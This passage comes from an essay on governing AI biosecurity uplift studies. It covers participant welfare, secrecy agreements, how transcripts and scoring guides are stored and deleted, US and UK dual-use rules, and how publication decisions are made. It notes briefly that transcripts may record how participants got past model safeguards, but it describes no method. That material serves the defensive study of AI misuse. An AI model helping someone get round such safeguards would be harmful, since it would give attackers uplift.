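Researchers can also change the task. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), practitioners found that working through an invented third person gave them some emotional distance, though the results may reflect real users' experience less well. An uplift study could, like RAND's scenarios, ask what a fictional group would do rather than what the participant would do. Pendse and colleagues suggest routines like those actors use to leave a role behind, including separate user accounts and chat applications for red-teaming and a chance to talk with colleagues about how it felt. Working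 at a secure site and leaving it at the end of the day, as OpenAI's experts did, may help in the same way.

Staff also need to ask participants how they are. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise observers to record how participants use the AI and to avoid guessing what they think or feel. That is sensible for measuring uplift, but an observer who follows the advice strictly could overlook a participant who is quietly miserable. A brief daily question would deal with this, as long as the answers are kept from the people who score the work.

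### Legal trouble and lasting secrecy

Participants may worry that their work could get them arrested. In the United States, the main federal biological weapons offences depend largely on what a person does or intends, and writing an answer for an approved study is very different from preparing an attack. British participants have more reason to be careful, because possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can itself be an offence. Academic research can count as a reasonable excuse, but a participant who took notes home without permission might find it harder to use that defence.

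Damage to reputation is probably more likely than prosecution, and it could matter most to participants who later need a visa or a security clearance. Participants who have promised secrecy cannot easily explain their involvement on their own. Researchers should therefore give every participant a signed letter that confirms the dates and the ethics approval and provides a telephone number for enquiries, without describing the tasks. They should also agree to keep that number working after the project ends.

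The nondisclosure agreement belongs in the consent discussion, since it may affect participants for longer than anything else in the study. They need to know its terms, including the penalty for breaking it, before they sign. A lifelong duty is hard to justify for information that may be in a textbook in five years, so the agreement could expire when the material becomes public or come up for review on a fixed date. It should explicitly let participants speak to a doctor, a lawyer, the ethics board and the authorities. Pendse and colleagues point out that such agreements may not stop participants from talking about their feelings, but a worried participant is unlikely to realize this without being told.

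The Code of Federal Regulations forbids consent forms that make participants give up their legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. A nonprofit could not avoid this rule by putting the waiver in a nondisclosure agreement that it treats as part of consent.

### Leaving with the knowledge

Participants can leave a study at any time without penalty, but they will still know what they learned in it, so their duty of secrecy has to continue after they leave. This is compatible with the right to withdraw if they accepted the duty beforehand and it is no heavier for them than for those who finish. It would not be compatible if the researchers withheld someone's wages until they made a new promise.

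If the board requests it, the form must also explain the consequences of withdrawing and how to withdraw in an orderly way. In an uplift study, a participant might return devices and spend ten minutes with a staff member, who should not ask for a reason or try to change the participant's mind. A participant who leaves without taking these steps has still withdrawn.

Some participants who withdraw will want their data deleted. The researchers can agree to discard answers and questionnaires, but they have a good reason to keep a short record of who saw which tasks and when, in case the material later leaks. They should tell participants about this record at the start and store it separately. Keeping the full transcript for the same purpose would be excessive.

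If the least sensitive tasks come first, participants who quit early because they dislike the work will learn little sensitive information. OpenAI instead gave its tasks in random order, which prevents practice and tiredness from affecting some tasks more than others. A study could get most of both benefits by starting everyone on the same harmless practice task, written in the style of the real ones, and inviting them to leave before the hazardous tasks begin.

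## Who controls the transcripts, answers and findings

After an uplift study ends, its files can be more dangerous than what any one participant remembers. Each participant saw only part of the material and will forget some of it, but the files contain every question, every answer and the graders' opinions about which answers were best. Anyone who copies the files gets all this without passing a background check or signing an agreement.

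Five outputs need particular care. The task texts show which problems specialists consider important. The scoring guides are usually more sensitive, because they have to describe an excellent answer, and few participants write one. Participants' good answers come closest to a usable plan. Chat transcripts contain the model's responses and may also show how participants got past any safeguards. Findings about where AI helps most could help an attacker decide when to trust a chatbot and when to look for an expert.

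If the tasks are harmless, researchers can treat most of these files like other research data. The table shows one cautious scheme for a study with hazardous tasks. No regulation requires it, and an ethics board could reasonably choose different periods.

| Output | Where to keep it | Who can open it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task texts | Encrypted study server | Task writers and session staff | When nobody plans to use the tasks again |
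| Scoring guides | A separate computer with no internet connection | Graders and one task writer | At the same time as the tasks |
| Good answers | The same offline computer | Graders, during grading sessions only | After a final check of the scores |
| Transcripts | Offline archive, without names | Approved analysts | On a fixed date, unless a review panel extends it |
| Findings on where AI helps most | Encrypted study server | Senior researchers and the developer's safeguards staff | Keep, and reconsider publication every year |

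Storing the tasks and scoring guides separately keeps a thief who breaks into one system from getting both questions and answers. Secrecy also protects the measurement. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public problem sets posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one set early, and for the other they asked participants not to look at the answers. A leaked private task would lose its value in the same way, and later AI models might learn its answers in training.

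### Copies, graders and deletion

Researchers can only protect or delete the copies they know about. Each task in Zhang and colleagues' study came with a PDF of the question, a new Google document for notes and a submission page, so one answer could exist in several places before anyone graded it. Hong and colleagues used a research database, Google Drive, an outside company that sequenced DNA samples, and monitoring tools from two suppliers. These arrangements are ordinary for low-hazard work. Before the first session of a study of attack planning, someone should list every system and supplier that will hold a copy, including the AI company, which may keep its own record of the conversations.

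Graders have to read the most sensitive answers, but they can do so without keeping copies. A study computer can display one answer at a time, block printing and downloads, and put the grader's name across the page. Graders enter scores in a form with fixed categories, because a free-text comment such as "this would work if step three came first" is itself hazardous. Two graders can score the same answer separately, and a third can settle large differences in the same room. These arrangements are slow and make it harder to recruit experts, who generally prefer to work at home. An automated grader avoids some of these problems, but running it on another company's servers creates another copy of the answers.

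Deleting a file from a shared folder often leaves copies in backups and in the accounts of people who downloaded it. One solution is to encrypt each batch of files with its own key from the start. On the deletion date, staff destroy every copy of the key, which makes any forgotten backup unreadable. They should record what they destroyed and when, without describing the contents. The Common Rule still requires institutions to keep a review board's records of a study for at least three years after the research ends.

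Paskov and colleagues followed a simple version of this approach in their own interviews with people who run uplift studies. They kept the recordings on encrypted systems, limited access to authorised staff, and deleted the recordings after transcribing and anonymising them. Deleting the recordings lost little because the transcripts preserved what the interviewees had said, but deleting the transcripts of an uplift study would lose much more.

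### What later researchers learned from old transcripts

The best evidence for keeping data comes from the Active Site trial. More than a year after the trial ended, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why so few people in the AI arm had succeeded at assembling DNA.

According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials for this task, and 56 of those 60 apparently chose correctly, but only 12 finished the task. It therefore looked as if 44 people knew what to use but failed at the lab work, which would suggest that manual skill was the main obstacle.

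The notebooks contradicted this. Many of the 56 had requested wrong items along with the correct ones, and some then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong materials, including the four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong, and another four had used the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the practical work, so the success rate at that stage was 12 out of 29 (41 per cent) rather than 12 out of 56 (21 per cent). Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 per cent as an upper figure because they can't know whether the others would have succeeded with the right materials.

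The correction matters for security because a better chatbot might help beginners who failed because of bad advice, but may not do much for those who failed because they were clumsy with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. They reached this conclusion without recruiting or training anyone, whereas a new trial of the same size would have needed about 150 more beginners.

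Keeping transcripts of attack planning for the same purpose would be harder to justify. But if researchers kept only a coded summary of whether the model's advice was right at each step, they might lose details that later turn out to matter, as happened with the original coded analysis of the DNA task. A better compromise is to keep the full transcripts for a limited period, perhaps two years, and let outside analysts apply to read them on site.

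Participants need to know how their data might be used later before they agree to take part. Under the Common Rule, a consent form for a study that collects identifiable information must say whether researchers might remove the identifying details and use the data in later research without asking again. Hong and colleagues' account of consent does not mention later use. A clear form would say which kinds of organisation might receive the transcripts, for what purpose and until when. It should also mention that researchers might put a participant's questions to newer models, because this would send the participant's words to an AI company again.

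Reanalysis can also reveal the task. Rodriguez and colleagues published the correct choice of materials along with their results. The information is harmless, but a new model tested on that part of the task may already have seen the answer.

### Whether US dual-use review reaches these studies

In the United States, the rules for dual-use review developed around experiments on pathogens and apply mainly to government-funded research. They may not cover an uplift study's files, even though those files seem an obvious subject for such review.

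The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) introduced regular review of government-funded or government-conducted research with certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins. It aimed to reduce the misuse of knowledge and information as well as physical products. A second policy, in 2014, covered oversight by research institutions, and guidance on work with potential pandemic pathogens followed in 2017. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, publications in 2012 about making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily prompted the rules on enhanced pathogens. The issue was therefore partly about what scientists should publish from the start of these policies.

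#### The 2024 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (May 2024) combined the earlier rules into one system, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Its binding requirements still covered only research with biological agents and toxins. For computational work, including work with AI, it offered voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to review research, regardless of who funded it, that could produce models capable of directly enabling the design of a new agent or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. As part of that review, institutions were to consider how to share results and datasets responsibly.

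That advice would suit an uplift study quite well, but the policy was aimed at researchers who build biological design tools, not volunteers who ask a chatbot for help. The U.S. Government also "strongly encouraged" organisations without federal life-sciences money to adopt similar procedures. The nonprofit in the earlier example could have ignored both suggestions without breaking any rule.

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, the White House issued an executive order on biological research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order told the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. That period ended in early September, and later that month Reason (2025) reported that the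 order's deadlines had passed with no new policy.

#### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight described in the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents. NIH announced it on 28 July in a notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. It also bans funding for life-sciences research abroad that involves countries, institutions or people the government considers a concern.

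The White House's high-risk life sciences policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, even if scientists use software to design a new biological agent. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The Office of Science and Technology Policy must convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

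The ban on dangerous experiments would therefore not cover the nonprofit's eighth week, even with a federal grant, because students writing plans at a computer are not doing research with a biological agent. Under the policy, reviewers should consider information hazards among the harmful consequences, but only when the research already involves an agent. The seven weeks of laboratory work would involve living material, but nobody would be trying to make it more dangerous. If a federally funded institution such as a university ran the study, its staff would have to check the work against the policy's definitions and would probably find within minutes that it did not meet them.

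Private studies have even less contact with the system. The U.S. Government strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight if they do the kinds of research the policy lists, and warns that not doing so may affect their future eligibility for funding. That warning would matter more to a university than to an AI company that has never applied for a biology grant. The government also says in the policy that a working group will explore further measures on privately funded research, and that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research will need new legislation.

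The provisions on publication are also weak for this purpose. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks them to identify covered research, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. But uplift studies are not usually covered research, and researchers often post them online before a journal reviews them.

In early December 2026, the new system was still incomplete. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees. Neither deadline requires anyone to review chatbot transcripts. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review arrangements are in place.

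### British rules on sensitive material

British law can apply to the files themselves. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information useful to a terrorist and, since 2019, to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The Terrorism Act 2006 restricts the circulation of publications that encourage or assist terrorism.

A scoring guide for a biological attack plan could easily meet the description in section 58. Researchers with a documented project could probably rely on academic research as a reasonable excuse, but a grader who kept a copy after the project ended would have a much weaker case. The comparable American law on instructions for weapons of mass destruction applies only if the person sharing them intends or knows that someone will use them to commit a crime. An American grader who kept the same copy might break a contract,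 and possibly export rules, but would probably not commit a terrorism offence.

Universities UK, which represents British universities, has published guidance on storing security-sensitive research material, written largely for research on terrorism and extremism. It recommends that researchers declare such material through the ethics process, keep it in a secure university store instead of on their own computers, and avoid passing it around. The university should also have someone who can answer questions from the police. Following the guidance doesn't give anyone immunity, but it helps a researcher show that the material belongs to an approved project.

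American uplift studies could use this system without the accompanying criminal law. A university officer would know that a sensitive collection exists, who can open it and when it is due to be deleted, without having to read it. British companies and nonprofits face more difficulty because they may not have a university store or ethics office, and a court might not regard a product test as academic research. They could still argue that they had some other reasonable excuse, but they would be wise to get legal advice before writing the tasks.

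### The case for openness and the case for withholding

Governments and companies use uplift studies to make decisions about AI models, so other people need to be able to check them. A reader who learns only that a model produced "no significant uplift" cannot tell whether the study had 200 participants or eight. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to tell from the reports companies publish with their models whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they planned something or took a multiple-choice test. Secrecy can also increase exposure, because a team that doesn't know about an earlier study may train new participants to investigate the same question.

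The basic argument for withholding material is that publication is irreversible, while withheld material can be released later. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a crude laboratory but never carried out the large attack it had planned. This example supports caution because open literature gave the group both the idea and a starting point, though it also shows that reading the literature was not enough for the group to carry out its plan.

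Of the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' sample, nine were public, four were under review, and three will probably never be published. The proportion of unpublished studies may well be higher among companies. Paskov and colleagues tried several times to recruit more people from industry, and they attribute the poor response mainly to limits on what company staff can disclose.

One proposal is a tiered system of documentation that gives each audience as much detail as it needs. The public would get the overall results and a harmless account of the methods, while vetted researchers or officials would get more. The advisory board that reviews a bioterrorism study for information hazards would include national security advisers.

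Tiered access is better than choosing between full publication and silence. Researchers can nearly always publish the number of participants, the time limit, the model versions, the type of task, the scoring scale and the number of dropouts. None of these details gives an attacker instructions. The main risk is in the upper tiers, because every recipient may create another copy. One expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues pointed out that information is very hard to control once it reaches the government, even if officials share it only with people who need it. It is therefore safer to let vetted readers view the data where it is held than to send it to them.

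#### Why the Scale AI team published

Zhang and colleagues found large uplift, which made the decision to publish harder than a reassuring result would have. Publishing risked drawing attention to the finding, a danger researchers call an attention hazard. The team accepted this risk by appealing to "informed openness", arguing that biosecurity specialists needed early evidence to prepare safeguards before the ability became common.

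Their argument is strong for the overall result. By 2026, millions of people were already using similar models, so someone who wanted to misuse one did not need a paper to suggest it, but officials needed evidence that novices could benefit. The argument is weaker for details about where AI helped most. Zhang and colleagues gave results for each problem set, identified the task with the largest gap between the two arms, and reported that AI users corrected more major errors. These findings are general enough to pose little danger, but they show that aggregated results can point readers towards particular uses. With a hazardous planning task, researchers might publish the average and withhold the breakdown.

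The statement in the paper gives the authors' reasons for publishing but does not mention an outside panel that approved them. The authors may have been right to publish, but authors' careers and reputations benefit from a striking result, so their judgement is easier to trust if someone without that interest has agreed.

#### Active Site's advisory board

The advisory board that authorised publication of Hong and colleagues' study had also advised on the study's design, and the acknowledgements list ten board members. The two funders represented on the board were Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that major AI developers founded. Hong and colleagues state that funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how the trial was run.

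That assurance does not cover publication, which the board had to authorise. The funders' two representatives on the ten-member board could not have outvoted the others, but they could have influenced them. Hong and colleagues do not say how the board decided, whether the representatives took part, or whether anyone asked for cuts. There is no sign that the representatives behaved improperly, but readers cannot tell whether they did.

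The trial had other protections against a result shaped to suit a funder. The researchers registered the trial before participants began and the statistical plan before they learned who had used AI, so they could not quietly change the main outcome. They also published their analysis code. But the main result was fairly reassuring for AI companies, so the board never had to decide whether to publish a finding of large and alarming uplift over a funder's objections.

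### RAND's disclosure framework applied to an invented finding

Atanda and colleagues offer a more structured way to make such decisions. They designed their framework for RAND's biosecurity research and tested its questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing projects. These tests show that researchers can use the framework, but not that it leads to better decisions.

Suppose the nonprofit completes its eight-week study. In the written part, the AI arm and the control arm score about the same on four of the five sets of questions. On the fifth, the AI arm scores three times as high. The nonprofit wants to publish but worries about revealing which set it was.

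Under the framework, the lead researcher would have filled in a ten-question form while drafting the proposal, long before this result. The form usually takes less than half an hour. It asks whether the project might discover a new information hazard, create another example of a known one or make an existing one worse. A researcher who answers no can skip the other questions about risk. Here the answer would have been "maybe", so the researcher would have described the information, who might misuse it, how bad the harm could be, how to reduce the risk and what good the information could do. The nonprofit's leaders could then have approved the project, asked for changes or stopped it.

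A second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The researcher completes it within eight weeks of the start or by the halfway point, whichever comes first. When the project ends, the researcher reviews both forms again before publication, in case the results are more dangerous than expected. The fifth set of questions becomes a concern at this stage.

The scoring then has five steps:

1. The researcher answers four questions about the likelihood of harm and four about its consequences, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose the likelihood scores are 3, 3, 2 and 4, and the consequence scores are 2, 2, 1 and 3.
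2. The researcher averages each group, which gives 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences.
3. The framework's scoring form converts the averages into "anchored" scores. Suppose these are also 3 and 2.
4. The researcher finds the two scores on a grid of 25 squares. A likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 count as intermediate risk.
5. The risk group leads to a recommendation. For intermediate risk, it is to continue the research and publish the results without hazardous information such as the methods or sensitive data.

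Low-risk findings need no restrictions. The recommendation is to share high-risk findings only with selected people who need them, and not to do critical-risk research at all. That last recommendation can't be applied once a study is over, though it is useful at the proposal stage, so the nonprofit would have to withhold any critical-risk findings.

In this case, the nonprofit would publish the overall scores and say that the benefit was concentrated in one area. It would not name the area or release the questions, answers or transcripts. It should still describe the time limit, the models and the scoring scale, because readers could not interpret the result if "without the methods" were taken literally. It could also privately tell the AI developers which set of questions was involved, so they could improve their safeguards.

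The numbers are less exact than they look, because a researcher who wants to publish can choose a 2 where a more cautious colleague would choose a 4. Atanda and colleagues also warn that the grid works badly for very unlikely but very severe disasters, because it can put a 0.01 per cent chance in the same category as a 1 per cent chance. For a disaster that would kill a million people, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. In such cases they recommend careful judgement and, where possible, a direct calculation.

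The organisation's leaders make the final decision. In difficult cases they can consult an independent review entity made up of internal and external experts, but its advice is not binding. At RAND, all decisions stay within the centre that developed the framework. This is efficient, and the leaders will at least have written reasons to consider, but it does not help much if they have an interest in the result.

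### Who should decide when the developer pays

An AI developer that funds an uplift study has good reasons to want a say in publication. Its staff may know that a seemingly harmless detail would help people get past a safeguard, and they may need a few weeks to fix a problem before others hear about it. But the developer also loses money if a study delays a model or frightens customers, so it could object to an embarrassing finding by claiming it is too dangerous to publish. Nonprofits can have the opposite interest, since an alarming result may attract attention and donations.

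One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power. Researchers who need access to an unreleased model, or hope for another grant from the same company, may not be able to insist on that right. Paskov and colleagues also cite laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations. These laws help a little, although a brief public statement is far from a full account of a study.

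The fairest arrangement is for the researchers and the developer to agree on the rules before anyone knows the result. Their contract could guarantee publication of the main result and basic methods, whatever the outcome. The developer would get the draft perhaps 30 days before publication and could ask the researchers to remove specific passages on security grounds. If the researchers disagreed, a small outside panel would decide. The developer could explain its concerns to the panel but would have no vote. If the panel removed anything, the researchers would disclose this in the published paper and explain why in general terms.

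Members of such a panel may be too cautious, because people will blame them for a harmful disclosure but probably not for a useful finding that nobody saw. It may also be hard to find members without ties to the field. Hong, for example, co-wrote Paskov and colleagues' paper, which recommends advisory boards, and Paskov helped design Hong and colleagues' trial. A government institute could supply some members with security experience, but a government may prefer to keep an awkward finding secret. A mixed panel would reduce these problems if neither the developer nor the researchers could remove its members during the study.

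The same contract should specify who owns the transcripts. If the only complete copy is on the developer's servers, the developer can delete the evidence or refuse later reanalysis, even if it has no control over the original paper. The researchers or an independent archive should hold a copy until the agreed deletion date, and the developer should not be able to move that date earlier on its own.
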